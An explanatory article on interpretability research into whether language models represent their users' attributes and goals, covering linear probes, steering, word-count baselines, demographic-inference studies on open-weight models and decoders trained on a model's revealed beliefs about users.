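# Do language models internally represent the goals of the user they are talking to?

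## What it would mean for a model to represent a user's goal

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. While processing a message, the network produces many intermediate numbers, and researchers have found that these contain information about the person who wrote the message. This information is the model's "user model". It may include the person's apparent age, beliefs and desires. How much it includes about their goals matters most for dual-use requests, where the same answer can serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one.

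Suppose two people each start a new conversation by asking "Which household cleaning products must not be mixed?" One wants to clean a bathroom safely with the bleach and limescale remover they have bought. The other wants to make a housemate ill. The answer is ordinary safety advice. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* warns that bleach produces toxic chloramines when mixed with ammonia, and chlorine gas when mixed with acids. The Alabama Department of Public Health's *Don't Mix Household Chemicals* (2025) notes that emergency rooms treat people who combined products by mistake.

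From the question alone, a model could work out that the writer knows English, probably has cleaning products at home, probably lacks the answer and wants a list. The words "must not" are some evidence that the purpose is safety. But the model's internal numbers are a fixed function of the text, so they are the same for both people and cannot distinguish them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that such numbers cannot provide more information about a property than the sentence itself does. Their proof concerned grammar, but the inequality behind it also applies to a writer's purposes.

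A model could tell apart users who send the same words only if it had more text, such as an earlier message, a stored profile that the product inserts, or instructions from the company running the service. Without that text, it can at most represent an estimate over everyone who might send those words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model should behave, recommends this way of thinking. It gives the example of 1,000 users sending a close variant of the question, most of them probably curious or careful, some of them perhaps not.

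### Four things a model might represent

"What the user wants" runs together several things that come apart in this example.

| | Meaning | The person cleaning | The person planning harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| User attribute | A trait such as age, gender, education or occupation | Adult, rents a flat | Adult, rents a flat |
| Belief | What the user takes to be true | Some products react dangerously | Some products react dangerously |
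| Communicative intent | What the user wants from this message | A list of combinations | A list of combinations |
| Further purpose | What the user means to do in the world with the answer | Avoid making the gas | Make the gas |

The two people can match on every row except the last. A model could therefore accurately represent a user's traits, beliefs and immediate wishes without representing the purpose that makes the request safe or dangerous. Strictly speaking, "harmful intent" means a further purpose of hurting someone, but many papers use the phrase for any request with harmful content.

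The distinction between communicative intent and further purpose has a basis in the philosophy of language. Paul Grice (1913–1988) separated what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work, meaning that she isn't going.

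Grice analysed speaker meaning in terms of a special kind of intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car. She intends the other driver to believe that his lights are off, to recognise that she intends this, and to believe it partly because of that recognition. The signal fails if he doesn't recognise her intention.

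A further purpose carries no such condition. The person with the bathroom to clean may never mention it, because the question works without it, and the person planning harm has good reason to hide the plan. Grice's account of how listeners fill in unstated meaning also assumes that both parties share a goal and know that they share it, and this assumption fails when a user conceals their purpose. So people routinely give evidence of their communicative intent, but they may withhold or falsify evidence of what they will do next. Success at inferring communicative intent is therefore weak evidence that a model can infer a user's further purpose.

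### Why a text predictor might model people at all

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives an influential explanation of why a language model would represent an author's intentions. People's beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and they produce an utterance to carry it out. A language model is trained only on the utterances, without labels for the intentions behind them, but it will predict the next sentence better if it has in effect inferred what sort of author is writing. For example, someone who has just written that rutabagas are sentient is likely to hold other unusual beliefs.

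Andreas conjectures that models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who produced a text, and of other agents mentioned in it. The conjecture also holds that these representations influence what the model writes, much as a person's state of mind influences what they say.

Andreas demonstrated both parts in a toy world with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believed one set of propositions, the second believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both sets, even where they contradicted each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, with no author labels. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average internal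 state for the first type of author, it generated propositions that fitted that type 89% of the time.

For real text, Andreas drew on work by Radford and colleagues, who in 2017 trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its units tracked whether a review was favourable, and predicted ratings that were not in the training data with 92% accuracy. Forcing that unit to an extreme value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote. A favourable tone is only a limited form of intention, and Andreas himself describes such findings as narrow and short of general representations of belief or desire.

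A chatbot also differs from these cases because it continues the assistant's side of a conversation in which the user is the other party. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes this situation better. It rejects the idea that a model simulates a single author at a time, arguing that what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, so a capable predictor has to model those too. For an assistant's reply, the surroundings include the user.

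On either view, training rewards only what improves prediction. A good reply to a beginner differs from a good reply to an expert, so representing the user's expertise helps a model predict the reply. If both people in the cleaning example would get the same list, distinguishing between them wouldn't help, even if an earlier message contains a clue that tells them apart. If the conjecture is right, models probably represent communicative intent, but it is much less certain that they represent the user's further purpose.

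### Reading and changing the numbers

Today's chatbots run on transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions, and a second module, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at its own position. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, both modules add their output to what is already there:

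new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

This running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. "Activations" is the general word for the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Because attention moves information between positions, the activations at the last word of a message can reflect something the user wrote several paragraphs earlier.

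A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from activations. They collect messages with known labels, say from people who want criticism of their work (label 1) and people who want praise (label 0), record the activation vector h for each, and fit a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for the first label and near 0 for the second. The term w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.5. Then w·h = 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, adding b gives 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. The probe puts the chance that this user wants criticism at 73%.

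Steering changes the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αv

The vector v is a direction in the space of activations, and α sets how far to move along it. A common choice for v is the average activation for one label minus the average for the other. With v = (1, 0, −1) and α = 0.5, the vector above becomes h' = (2.5, −1, 0). Applied to h', the same probe gives sigmoid(2.5), about 0.92. This increase follows from the arithmetic alone, so it isn't evidence about the model. The test is whether the reply, which the remaining layers compute from h', becomes more critical.

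Both operations require access to the model's activations, which outside researchers generally don't have for the leading commercial systems. Most published results therefore come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are usually far smaller.

### Three tests

A claim that a model represents some property of its user should pass three tests. A probe should be able to decode the property from the model's activations. The probe should still succeed when the wording of the message does not itself reveal the property. Changing the activations along the relevant direction should also change what the model does.

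Being able to decode a user's goal from a model's activations is weak evidence that the model represents it. Pimentel and colleagues showed that, under a mild assumption, activations preserve all the information in the text. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore recover anything the text determines, whether or not the model had done any work to compute it. They concluded that researchers should use the best probe available, but most researchers prefer simple probes because they want to know how accessible the model has made the information. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this accessibility by what activations offer beyond a baseline.

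Comparing a probe's result with a baseline can make it less impressive. Pimentel and colleagues looked for information about parts of speech in BERT, an early language model from Google. They found more than in a control without sentence context in only five of eleven languages. Most of the information the probe needed was already in the individual word.

For claims about users the danger is vocabulary. If everyone in the data who wants criticism writes "be blunt", a probe can score perfectly by detecting "blunt". Researchers guard against this in several ways:

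- They hold out phrasings, training the probe on some ways of expressing the intent and testing it on wordings it has never met.
- They run a word-count baseline, a classifier that receives only which words occur. If it does as well as the probe, the activations have added nothing.
- They shuffle the labels at random and train the probe again. Whatever accuracy survives comes from the probe's capacity to memorise or from quirks of a small sample.

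The last of these is similar to the "control task" that Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They compared a probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones and called the difference selectivity. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), this kind of check caught a false result. Nonlinear probes for an object's colour looked successful in all six models, until control probes with no real signal to detect matched or beat every one of them. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, applied all three safeguards to the question of whether a person sharing finished work wanted recognition or evaluation.

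If a model passes the wording test, its activations combine the words into something that word counts miss. Passing does not mean that the model represents the person behind the text.

Steering tests whether the model uses the information, since a probe can find something a layer computes even if no later layer reads it. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, reported such a case in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google. People tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett found that the model encodes this difference, because a direction they computed from 756 matched pairs of prompts also separated paper from settled outcomes in held-out prompts. They then added that direction, at several strengths and with both signs, while the model chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs.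 The median change was zero at every strength. The average bet rose by about 7 francs with one sign and about 12 with the other, whereas effective steering would have raised it with one sign and lowered it with the other. They steered at only one layer and along one direction, so another intervention might still have worked.

Steering with a probe's direction can fail even when the probe is about as accurate as one that steers successfully. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) compared two probes of nearly equal accuracy at the same layer, one for eagerness to use tools and one for calibration of risk. Steering with the tool direction changed the model's behaviour as intended, but steering with the risk direction only suppressed behaviour.

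The behaviour that steering changes can also include a revealed belief, which is an assumption about the user that shows in the model's answers to follow-up questions. A positive steering result needs its own control, usually a random direction of the same length, since any large enough push may disturb the output. Even then, Barez and colleagues caution, steering may alter several features at once, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. A failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network (*Excess Separability*, 2026).

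There is a philosophical reason to require the steering test. One of Harding's criteria for saying that a system represents a property is that the system uses information about the property to perform a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses this criterion and objects to tying representation to one task at a time, because a real representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. That requirement seems right for a user's goal. A direction that changes replies to one template about birthday presents is much weaker evidence that the model represents the goal than one that changes advice, tone and refusals together.

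### How to read the scores

Papers that test probes as detectors often report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a random message from someone with a harmful purpose than to a random message from someone without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks cases. To act on the scores, someone has to choose a cut-off, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent messages that score above it. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have quite different false-positive rates at the chosen cut-off, because AUROC summarises performance over every possible cut-off, including ones that would flag most innocent messages.

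The base rate is the share of all cases that have the property being tested for. If one in 1,000 people who ask about cleaning products means harm, the base rate is 0.1%. Neither AUROC nor the false-positive rate depends on the base rate, because AUROC compares one case from each group and the false-positive rate counts only innocent cases. Researchers often build test sets that are half harmful and half innocent, and a score on such a set does not show how rare harmful purposes are among the people who actually ask.

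## Reading a user's age, gender, education and class from activations

User attributes are easier to study than purposes because researchers can label them, and the label usually holds for a whole conversation. Some of the best-known work on them began when Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard, was using ChatGPT in Portuguese, where many words change with the gender of the person they describe. *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024) recounts that ChatGPT used a masculine form for her until she mentioned wearing a dress, and then switched to a feminine adjective. Viégas and Wattenberg wondered whether ChatGPT had an internal model of her gender and, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Black Box* (2025), what else it might be inferring.

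Yida Chen led the study that followed in 2024, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. The team looked for the user's age, gender, education and class in the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta.

### Probes for role-played users

Real conversations rarely come with reliable facts about the user, so the team had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced 2,900 to 4,500 conversations per attribute.

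They then trained two kinds of linear probe. For "reading" probes, they added text like "I think the age of this user is" to the end of the conversation and took the activations at the end of that text. For "control" probes, which they used for steering, they took the activations at the end of the user's message. Reading probes therefore detect what the model can infer about the user when prompted, while control probes detect what it has inferred without that prompt.

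| Attribute | Groups | Guessing the commonest group | Reading probe | Control probe | Classifier that sees only wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Child, adolescent, adult, older adult | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | Female, male | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | Some education, high school, college or more | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
| Socioeconomic status | Lower, middle, upper | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

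The probes score very high, but so does the word-count baseline in the last column. Garg (2026) built this baseline in *How High Is 0.6?* from the same conversations, using single words, pairs of words and short runs of letters. All four reading probes fall within the baseline's margin of error, and all four control probes score below it.

The chatbots playing the users had instructions to reflect the attribute, so their text reveals it. Some of the telling words were typical of the particular chatbot playing the user. On Llama-2-Chat's conversations about socioeconomic status, a baseline that Garg trained on conversations from the same chatbot scored 97%, while one trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored 90%. Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a representation of the user. Settling this would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the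 attribute.

### Changing the picture, and showing it to the user

Steering can show that a model's representation of the user affects its replies, which a classifier of the user's wording cannot show. In an example from Viégas and Wattenberg, a user in Boston asks how to get to Hawaii for a vacation. When the model's representation of socioeconomic status is set to "middle", it offers direct or connecting flights. When the representation is set to "low", the model says there are no direct flights from Boston to Hawaii and suggests connecting through a city such as Los Angeles. The user's message was the same both times, so the intervention changed a factual claim as well as the tone.

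The team also built a dashboard that showed the model's apparent assumptions about the user during a chat and let people change them. Participants in an early user study were very interested and surprised that a chatbot might have a model of its user. Five felt some discomfort. One participant found "an uncomfortable element" in the thought of an AI analysing them behind the screen. Another reasoned that if the user model was always there, it was better to be able to see and adjust it. People enjoyed testing the system and found their own examples of bias, and some trusted it less afterwards.

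A 2025 follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, extended the work to several open-weight models and used causal mediation analysis, a method for finding out whether a cause has its effect through some intermediate step. Here the cause is an attribute evident in the conversation, the intermediate step is the model's representation of that attribute, and the effect is the reply. The analysis had two parts:

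1. Vary the user's attribute in the text and measure, with a probe, how far the representation moves.
2. Move the representation directly, leaving the text alone, and measure how the reply changes.

For the second part, they steered the models on 120 user requests. Steering had the same effects on the output as supplying information about the user in the prompt. As they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the model suggested gradually rose too. They found that the internal representation of the user causally affected the output in every model they tested.

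Together the two parts show that a user's attribute can affect the reply through the model's representation of it, but not how much of the ordinary effect happens this way, since a word in the prompt might also influence the reply directly. A more direct test is to keep the word but hold the representation fixed. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one such trial on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. A user asked for practical advice on staying calm during turbulence. Adding one emoji moved the gender probe from male (0.88) to female (0.90), and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the author kept the emoji but steered the representation back towards male, the extra reassurance disappeared. This is consistent with the emoji affecting the reply through the represented gender, but it is a single example.

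### Does the probe read the user or the words?

When someone writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the socioeconomic probe predicts a wealthy user. This might be because the model has inferred something about the writer, or because the word "Rolls-Royce" is associated with wealth. Viégas and Wattenberg ask whether the system contains "a world model or a word model".

To find out, they compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", using brands that ranged from Kia and Hyundai to Bugatti and Rolls-Royce. A probe that responds only to the brand would give similar readings for both sentences. If it tracks the user, its readings should rise with the car's price in the first sentence and hardly change in the second. They also tried "My dad has a Rolls-Royce car", a subtler case because a father's wealth is evidence about his child. They took the results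 as support for the view that the language model represents the user, rather than simply associating words.

*What gives you away* reports less clear-cut evidence. Its main experiment used 520 pairs of messages that differed in one feature, such as an emoji, a typo or the word "cheapest". Adding an emoji flipped the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The probe assigned a 0.94 probability that the user was male for a neutral question, 0.996 for "As a dad of three", and only about 0.5 for "As a mum of three".

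The arithmetic explains the last figure, which looks absurd. The sum that enters the sigmoid, w·h + b, was about 2.75 for a neutral message, which is already a strongly male reading. "Dad" raised the sum by about 2.75, to 5.5, and "mum" lowered it by the same amount, to 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5. The male starting point may be a fact about the model, but it may also come from the probe's constant b, which depends on the role-played conversations used for training.

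The gender probe scored "My husband and I" as 0.97 male, slightly higher than the neutral question. A probe that responded to any male word would produce this increase, whereas one that tracked the user should presumably have given a lower score. The post's author doubts that such a small difference would replicate, and reports other checks in which the readings for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status did follow the user. Only the readings from a mood probe partly reflected the general tone of the conversation instead of the user's emotions.

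### Distractors, names and occupations

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, designed their training data to separate the user's attributes from other people's. They made 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which a user states their gender (male or female), race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), spread evenly over the combinations. Each dialogue also mentions somebody with different attributes, as in "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich". A probe cannot succeed by detecting the word "rich", because poor users mention it too. They added 500 prompts that disclosed nothing about the user, mostly factual questions and programming tasks, and translated a quarter of all the prompts into ten other languages.

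The study tested four models: OLMo2-1B from an American non-profit, Qwen3 14B from China, GPT-OSS 20B from OpenAI and Magistral 24B from France. The probes' AUROC for all three attributes exceeded 0.98 in the three larger models and 0.92 in OLMo2-1B. The probes still worked when users only implied an attribute. In one test message, a user who is six months pregnant describes how a poor Black man gave up his seat at the bus stop. The probes' accuracy fell very little over five or more turns after the user disclosed the attribute.

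A classifier that counts single words fails when distractors are present, but one that counts word pairs could still detect "I'm poor". Word counts are a harder way to explain the results for names and occupations, because the user doesn't state the attribute. When users gave only a name, Magistral's probes predicted the gender most common for their first name with an AUROC of 0.989, and the race most common for their last name with an AUROC of 0.984. A word-count classifier trained only on statements such as "I'm a woman" would not have learned to associate "Molly" with either gender.

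Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote 25 messages for each of 50 jobs and compared the probes' readings with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when their order is the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

| | Inferred gender and share of women in the job | Inferred class and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
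| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

The models' associations also resemble people's. In an earlier survey, 398 Americans placed 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. GPT-OSS ordered about 80% of item pairs the same way as the respondents for gender and race, and 68% for class. Because OLMo's training text is public, the researchers could look there for a source of its associations. The more often the text described people in an occupation as women, the more female the reading from OLMo's activations was for a user with that job (a correlation of 0.80).

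These results again raise some doubt about whether the probes track the user or only the words. "I work as a nanny" could shift the gender probe's output because the model infers something about the speaker, or because the word "nanny" has female associations wherever it occurs. Training with distractors made the probes ignore a neighbour whose wealth or gender the user states outright, but they might not ignore a neighbour's job. Comparing "I'm a nanny" with "my neighbour is a nanny" would separate the two explanations, as the Rolls-Royce test did for wealth.

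Steering also shifted the models' answers systematically in this study. The researchers asked the models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the user's name was Luna or Max, and whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. They sampled 100 answers at each steering strength. All three questions test what the models believe about the user, and a forced choice between two names is probably easier to shift than open-ended advice.

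### Advice from GPT-5

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested for effects on advice. They asked GPT-5, a commercial model from OpenAI, to choose between two occupations for a user, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. They used 200 pairs and asked about each five times. When the user asked "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined to choose more than 98% of the time and requested more context. It did choose when the question left gender out and the system prompt contained a stored "memory" of the sport the user played. It recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men, and in 62.5% when it was associated with women.

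The paper's methods section describes the measure as the share of "stereotypical recommendations". If "stereotypical" means matching the inferred gender, the second figure would be the share of stereotypically female jobs, and the gap would be wider. The stored sport changed the advice under either interpretation.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe this as the model acting on an inferred gender. They may be right, but they could not read GPT-5's activations to check. A model might associate boxing with physically demanding work without representing the user's gender. Their test with first names makes this alternative less likely. GPT-OSS suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba twice as often to users with female-sounding names, and suggested jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting over twice as often to users with male-sounding names. Gender seems to be the only plausible link between a first name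 and these suggestions.

### Real users are harder to read

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented users. Two tests used real people, and their results conflict. Chen and colleagues trained probes on role-played conversations and applied them, without further training, to comments by Reddit users who had reported their gender. The probes identified gender correctly 89.5% of the time. Reddit comments differ substantially from role-played conversations, so the probes must have learned something more general than one chatbot's style of role-play. A word-count baseline on the same comments would show how much of this accuracy came from vocabulary.

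Probes gave much weaker results on real conversations with chatbots. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used two collections of about 8,000 and 26,500 conversations, whose participants had reported their own age, gender, education, ethnicity and other traits. They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and scored them with macro F1, which penalises missed cases and false alarms and gives each group equal weight. The probes generally beat the baselines in some later layers. The best scores were about 40 out of 100 with all groups included, and about 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would give around 50.

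The researchers also prompted a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, to name each user's attributes. On only two of the seven attributes, gender and English proficiency, it did better than always naming the most common group.

The conversations probably explain part of the difference. In the larger collection, three quarters began with a ready-made opening, such as a request for café recommendations, which leaves users little room to talk about themselves. People who use a chatbot every day with its memory switched on may reveal far more. Accuracy could also be low because the model has a confident but mistaken picture of the user. For this reason, *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) argues for training decoders on what a model believes about a user instead of on the facts.

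### When the person at the keyboard changes

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of Llama-3.2 3B posted online, examined how quickly the model updates its inference about a user's age. Its author trained age probes on 600 of the role-played conversations from the dashboard project and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write 96 new ones. In each new conversation, the user's first two messages fitted one age group and the next three fitted another. In half of them, the change was announced. In one, a boy asking about dinosaurs has to go to bed, and his mother takes over the computer. In the other half, the change came without warning. For example, questions about a pirate teddy bear were followed by a request for a memo about project deadlines.

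After an announcement, the probe's reading switched to the new age group almost at once. Without one, it took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the group. The reading switched to "adolescent" immediately in every conversation, which could mean that adolescents are easy to recognise or that the probe tends towards that answer when the evidence is unclear. The fast switching could also mean that the probe responds only to the vocabulary of the latest message.

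*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that stereotyped cues could override the gender that users had stated at the start of a conversation.

The age study also shows that asking a model what it has inferred can be unreliable, because the model can fail to report information that is available in its activations. Some of the probes reached 95% accuracy, but the model overwhelmingly answered "child" when asked for the user's age group. Steering it towards the correct group made its answers more accurate, and steering it away made them less accurate.

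### From attributes to goals

The attribute studies make it more plausible that a model could also represent a user's goals as a direction in its activations. They show that models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, can combine scattered cues into a direction that probes can read, and that shifting the activations along this direction changes the content of replies. If a model represented a user's goals this way, researchers could find the representation with the same methods.

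Even a probe that read a user's age, gender, education and class perfectly would reveal very little about the user's purpose. In the earlier case, one in 1,000 people who ask about cleaning products means harm. If some attribute is twice as common among those people as among everyone else, 40% against 20%, then out of a million people asking, 400 of the 1,000 who mean harm have it, and so do 199,800 of the 999,000 who don't. The chance that a user with the attribute means harm is therefore 400 in 200,200, or about 0.2%, up from 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for any rare purpose that is only loosely related to these attributes.

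A model also has less text to learn users' goals from. The readings from OLMo's activations follow its training text, where an occupation and the worker's gender often appear together. Text that pairs an ordinary question with what the person later did with the answer is surely much rarer.

The finding about conversation topic is the most closely related to goals. Neplenbroek and colleagues placed questions about salary, benefits, law, politics and health after real conversations and tested which features best predicted the models' advice. Topic was generally a stronger predictor than any demographic trait. Models recommended lower salaries after conversations about job searches or tight budgets, and higher ones after conversations about luxury travel. Discussing a job search reveals something about what a user is trying to do, but the analysis related topics to answers without looking inside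 the models. It therefore cannot show whether a model represents finding work as the user's goal or represents only the subject of the conversation.

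## Decoders that report what a model assumes about its user

Training probes on users' true attributes is a problem when the model is wrong about a user. If a chatbot takes a female engineer for a man, the advice it gives her depends on that mistaken assumption. A probe that outputs "male" has read the model correctly, but it is marked wrong because the training label is "female". Training then pushes the probe towards any clue in the activations that she is a woman, including clues the model never uses.

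In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce therefore labelled conversations with what the model assumed about the user instead of what was true.

### How behaviour reveals a belief

Suppose a user asks "Where can I renew my driver's license?" without naming a country. If the model sends them to a renewal centre in Tokyo, it has assumed that they live in Japan. Choi and colleagues call this assumption a revealed belief, and they measure it in four steps:

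1. Add a follow-up request to the conversation. A good answer should depend on the attribute, but the request should not mention it.
2. Sample several replies from the model.
3. Ask a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which value of the attribute each reply assumed, with "none of the above" as an option. Repeat the question with the options in different orders, in case the order affects the answer.
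4. Average the probabilities. If Japan gets 0.8 and no other option gets more than 0.1, the revealed belief is Japan.

The result depends on the follow-up request. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1 to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. For real conversations they used two other requests, a Wikipedia-style infobox and an obituary, and kept only the conversations where both gave the same gender. These requests worked for gender in the 8B model (8 billion parameters), but the researchers found none without a heavy bias for the 70B model or for other attributes. In such cases a model may have no single belief about the user, only tendencies that vary with the task.

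Choi and colleagues judge any method of reading the user model by two criteria. "Consistency" means that the reading matches the revealed belief. "Control" means that steering the reading also changes the reply. For example, steering it from female to male should change a recommendation for a wedding from a dress to a suit. They accept that these criteria do not identify one true representation, but argue that predicting behaviour, including behaviour after interventions, is enough for most purposes.

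### Training a decoder on the model's own assumptions

A linear probe scores one attribute, whereas a decoder can answer open-ended questions about a model's activations. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) proposed this kind of decoder, which is a second language model that takes the activations as input. Choi and colleagues built one to report what a model assumes about its user. They initialized it with the weights of the model being studied, because their earlier work had suggested that models have privileged access to their own representations. They insert activations from the user's message into a row of placeholder tokens and add a question, such as what nationality the model assumes the user has.

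The training data covered 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, the researchers generated system prompts that reveal it and user messages whose answers depend on it. In one example, the system prompt reveals that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day.

They kept an example only if the model's revealed belief matched the intended value and the system prompt had made that value more likely. The second condition is needed because a model may favor the intended value by default. Suppose a model gives American answers 70% of the time without any information about the user. If a system prompt places the user in Ohio and the figure stays at 70%, an American answer matches the intended value but gives no evidence that the model used the prompt. The filter kept about 79,000 of 399,000 examples for the 8B model and 110,000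 of 422,000 for the 70B model.

The decoder received activations only from the user's message, not from the system prompt. The question about calories contains nothing about exercise habits, so the decoder can identify them only if the model has carried information forward from the system prompt. But the system prompts often state the attribute outright, and carrying forward a stated attribute is easier than inferring one from subtle clues.

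The same decoder can steer. The researchers write ten questions with the answers they want, for instance that the user lives in Lebanon when the model has assumed Switzerland. They then adjust the activations h in small steps:

h ← h + η × (gradient of log p(wanted answers | questions, h))

The gradient gives the direction of change that most increases the probability p of the wanted answers, and η sets the step size. After 20 steps using a standard refinement of this rule, the researchers put the altered activations back into the subject model and look at its reply. This method computes a new direction for each message, while an ordinary steering vector is fixed.

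### Results on real users

For a realistic test, Choi and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people who had answered a survey about themselves. On the 8B model, the decoder identified the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' true gender did.

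The difference between 61% and 73% is the main evidence that the decoder reads the model's assumption, even when that assumption is wrong. Neither figure is high, and the 73% would be easier to judge against a baseline that always guesses the most common revealed belief.

On the 70B model, the decoder was right about the user's gender in 47% of cases, compared with 26% when the researchers asked the model an open question and 6% when they asked a multiple-choice question. Guessing between male and female would be right about half the time, so the decoder did no better than chance, and the 6% probably reflects refusals to choose more than wrong choices. The decoder may have accurately read a model that was often wrong, but the researchers could not check this because they had no usable revealed belief for the larger model. They suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become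 more capable. However, two models are weak evidence for a trend, and the difference may instead arise because companies train some models more heavily to avoid guessing a user's gender.

Asking the model worked well on synthetic self-descriptions that hinted at a user's country, occupation or religion, where it beat a decoder that had not been trained on those attributes.

### A decoder that could read but not steer

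Choi and colleagues compared a decoder that read the residual stream at every layer with one that read only a middle layer (layer 15 of the 8B model). The two were about equally good at reading the model's assumptions about its user. Steering through the all-layer decoder usually changed the model's behaviour to match the new assumption. Steering through the single-layer decoder changed the decoder's answer but had much less effect on the model's behaviour.

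They did not establish why. One possible explanation is that the old attribute is still available in earlier layers. As the model writes a reply, every layer attends to the user's message. A change at layer 15 affects that layer and later ones, but earlier layers still use the original activations.

Another explanation is that the gradient finds changes that alter the decoder's answer without altering anything the model uses. One result that favours this explanation comes from a third decoder, which read the "keys" and "values" (the numbers that attention looks up at earlier positions) in every layer. It also read well but failed to steer the model, so covering all the layers is not enough to make steering work.

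The other result came from changing the model without using a decoder. The researchers traced which neurons led Llama to name a particular country, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Strengthening the neurons for France made the model more likely to give France as the user's country. The single-layer decoder's answers followed this change as well as the all-layer decoder's did, though neither had been trained on such interventions. So the single-layer decoder responds when the model's assumption changes, but many other changes can also flip its answer.

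Decoders trained on Pan and colleagues' more general questions read the synthetic self-descriptions almost perfectly, but they steered the model less well than decoders trained on user attributes.

### Decoders that show their evidence

A decoder is itself a large network, so its answer comes with no visible reasons. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) limits the decoder's input to information that people can inspect. For each token, an encoder scores 32,768 directions in activation space, called concepts, and passes only the 16 strongest to the decoder. The encoder never receives the question, so its selection cannot be tailored to a particular answer.

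They first trained the encoder and decoder on web text, where the decoder predicted the next 16 tokens from the concepts active in the previous 16. They then trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 user attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. Once the encoder had been trained on 36 million tokens of web text, this decoder was about as accurate as one given the full activations.

The concepts make some answers easier to check. In one example, the system prompt mentioned the user's "male-pattern genetic predispositions" and the user asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant active concepts included one for the name Jeff and one for Luis. Information associated with men had evidently reached the decoder, although two first names are indirect evidence of what the model believed about this user.

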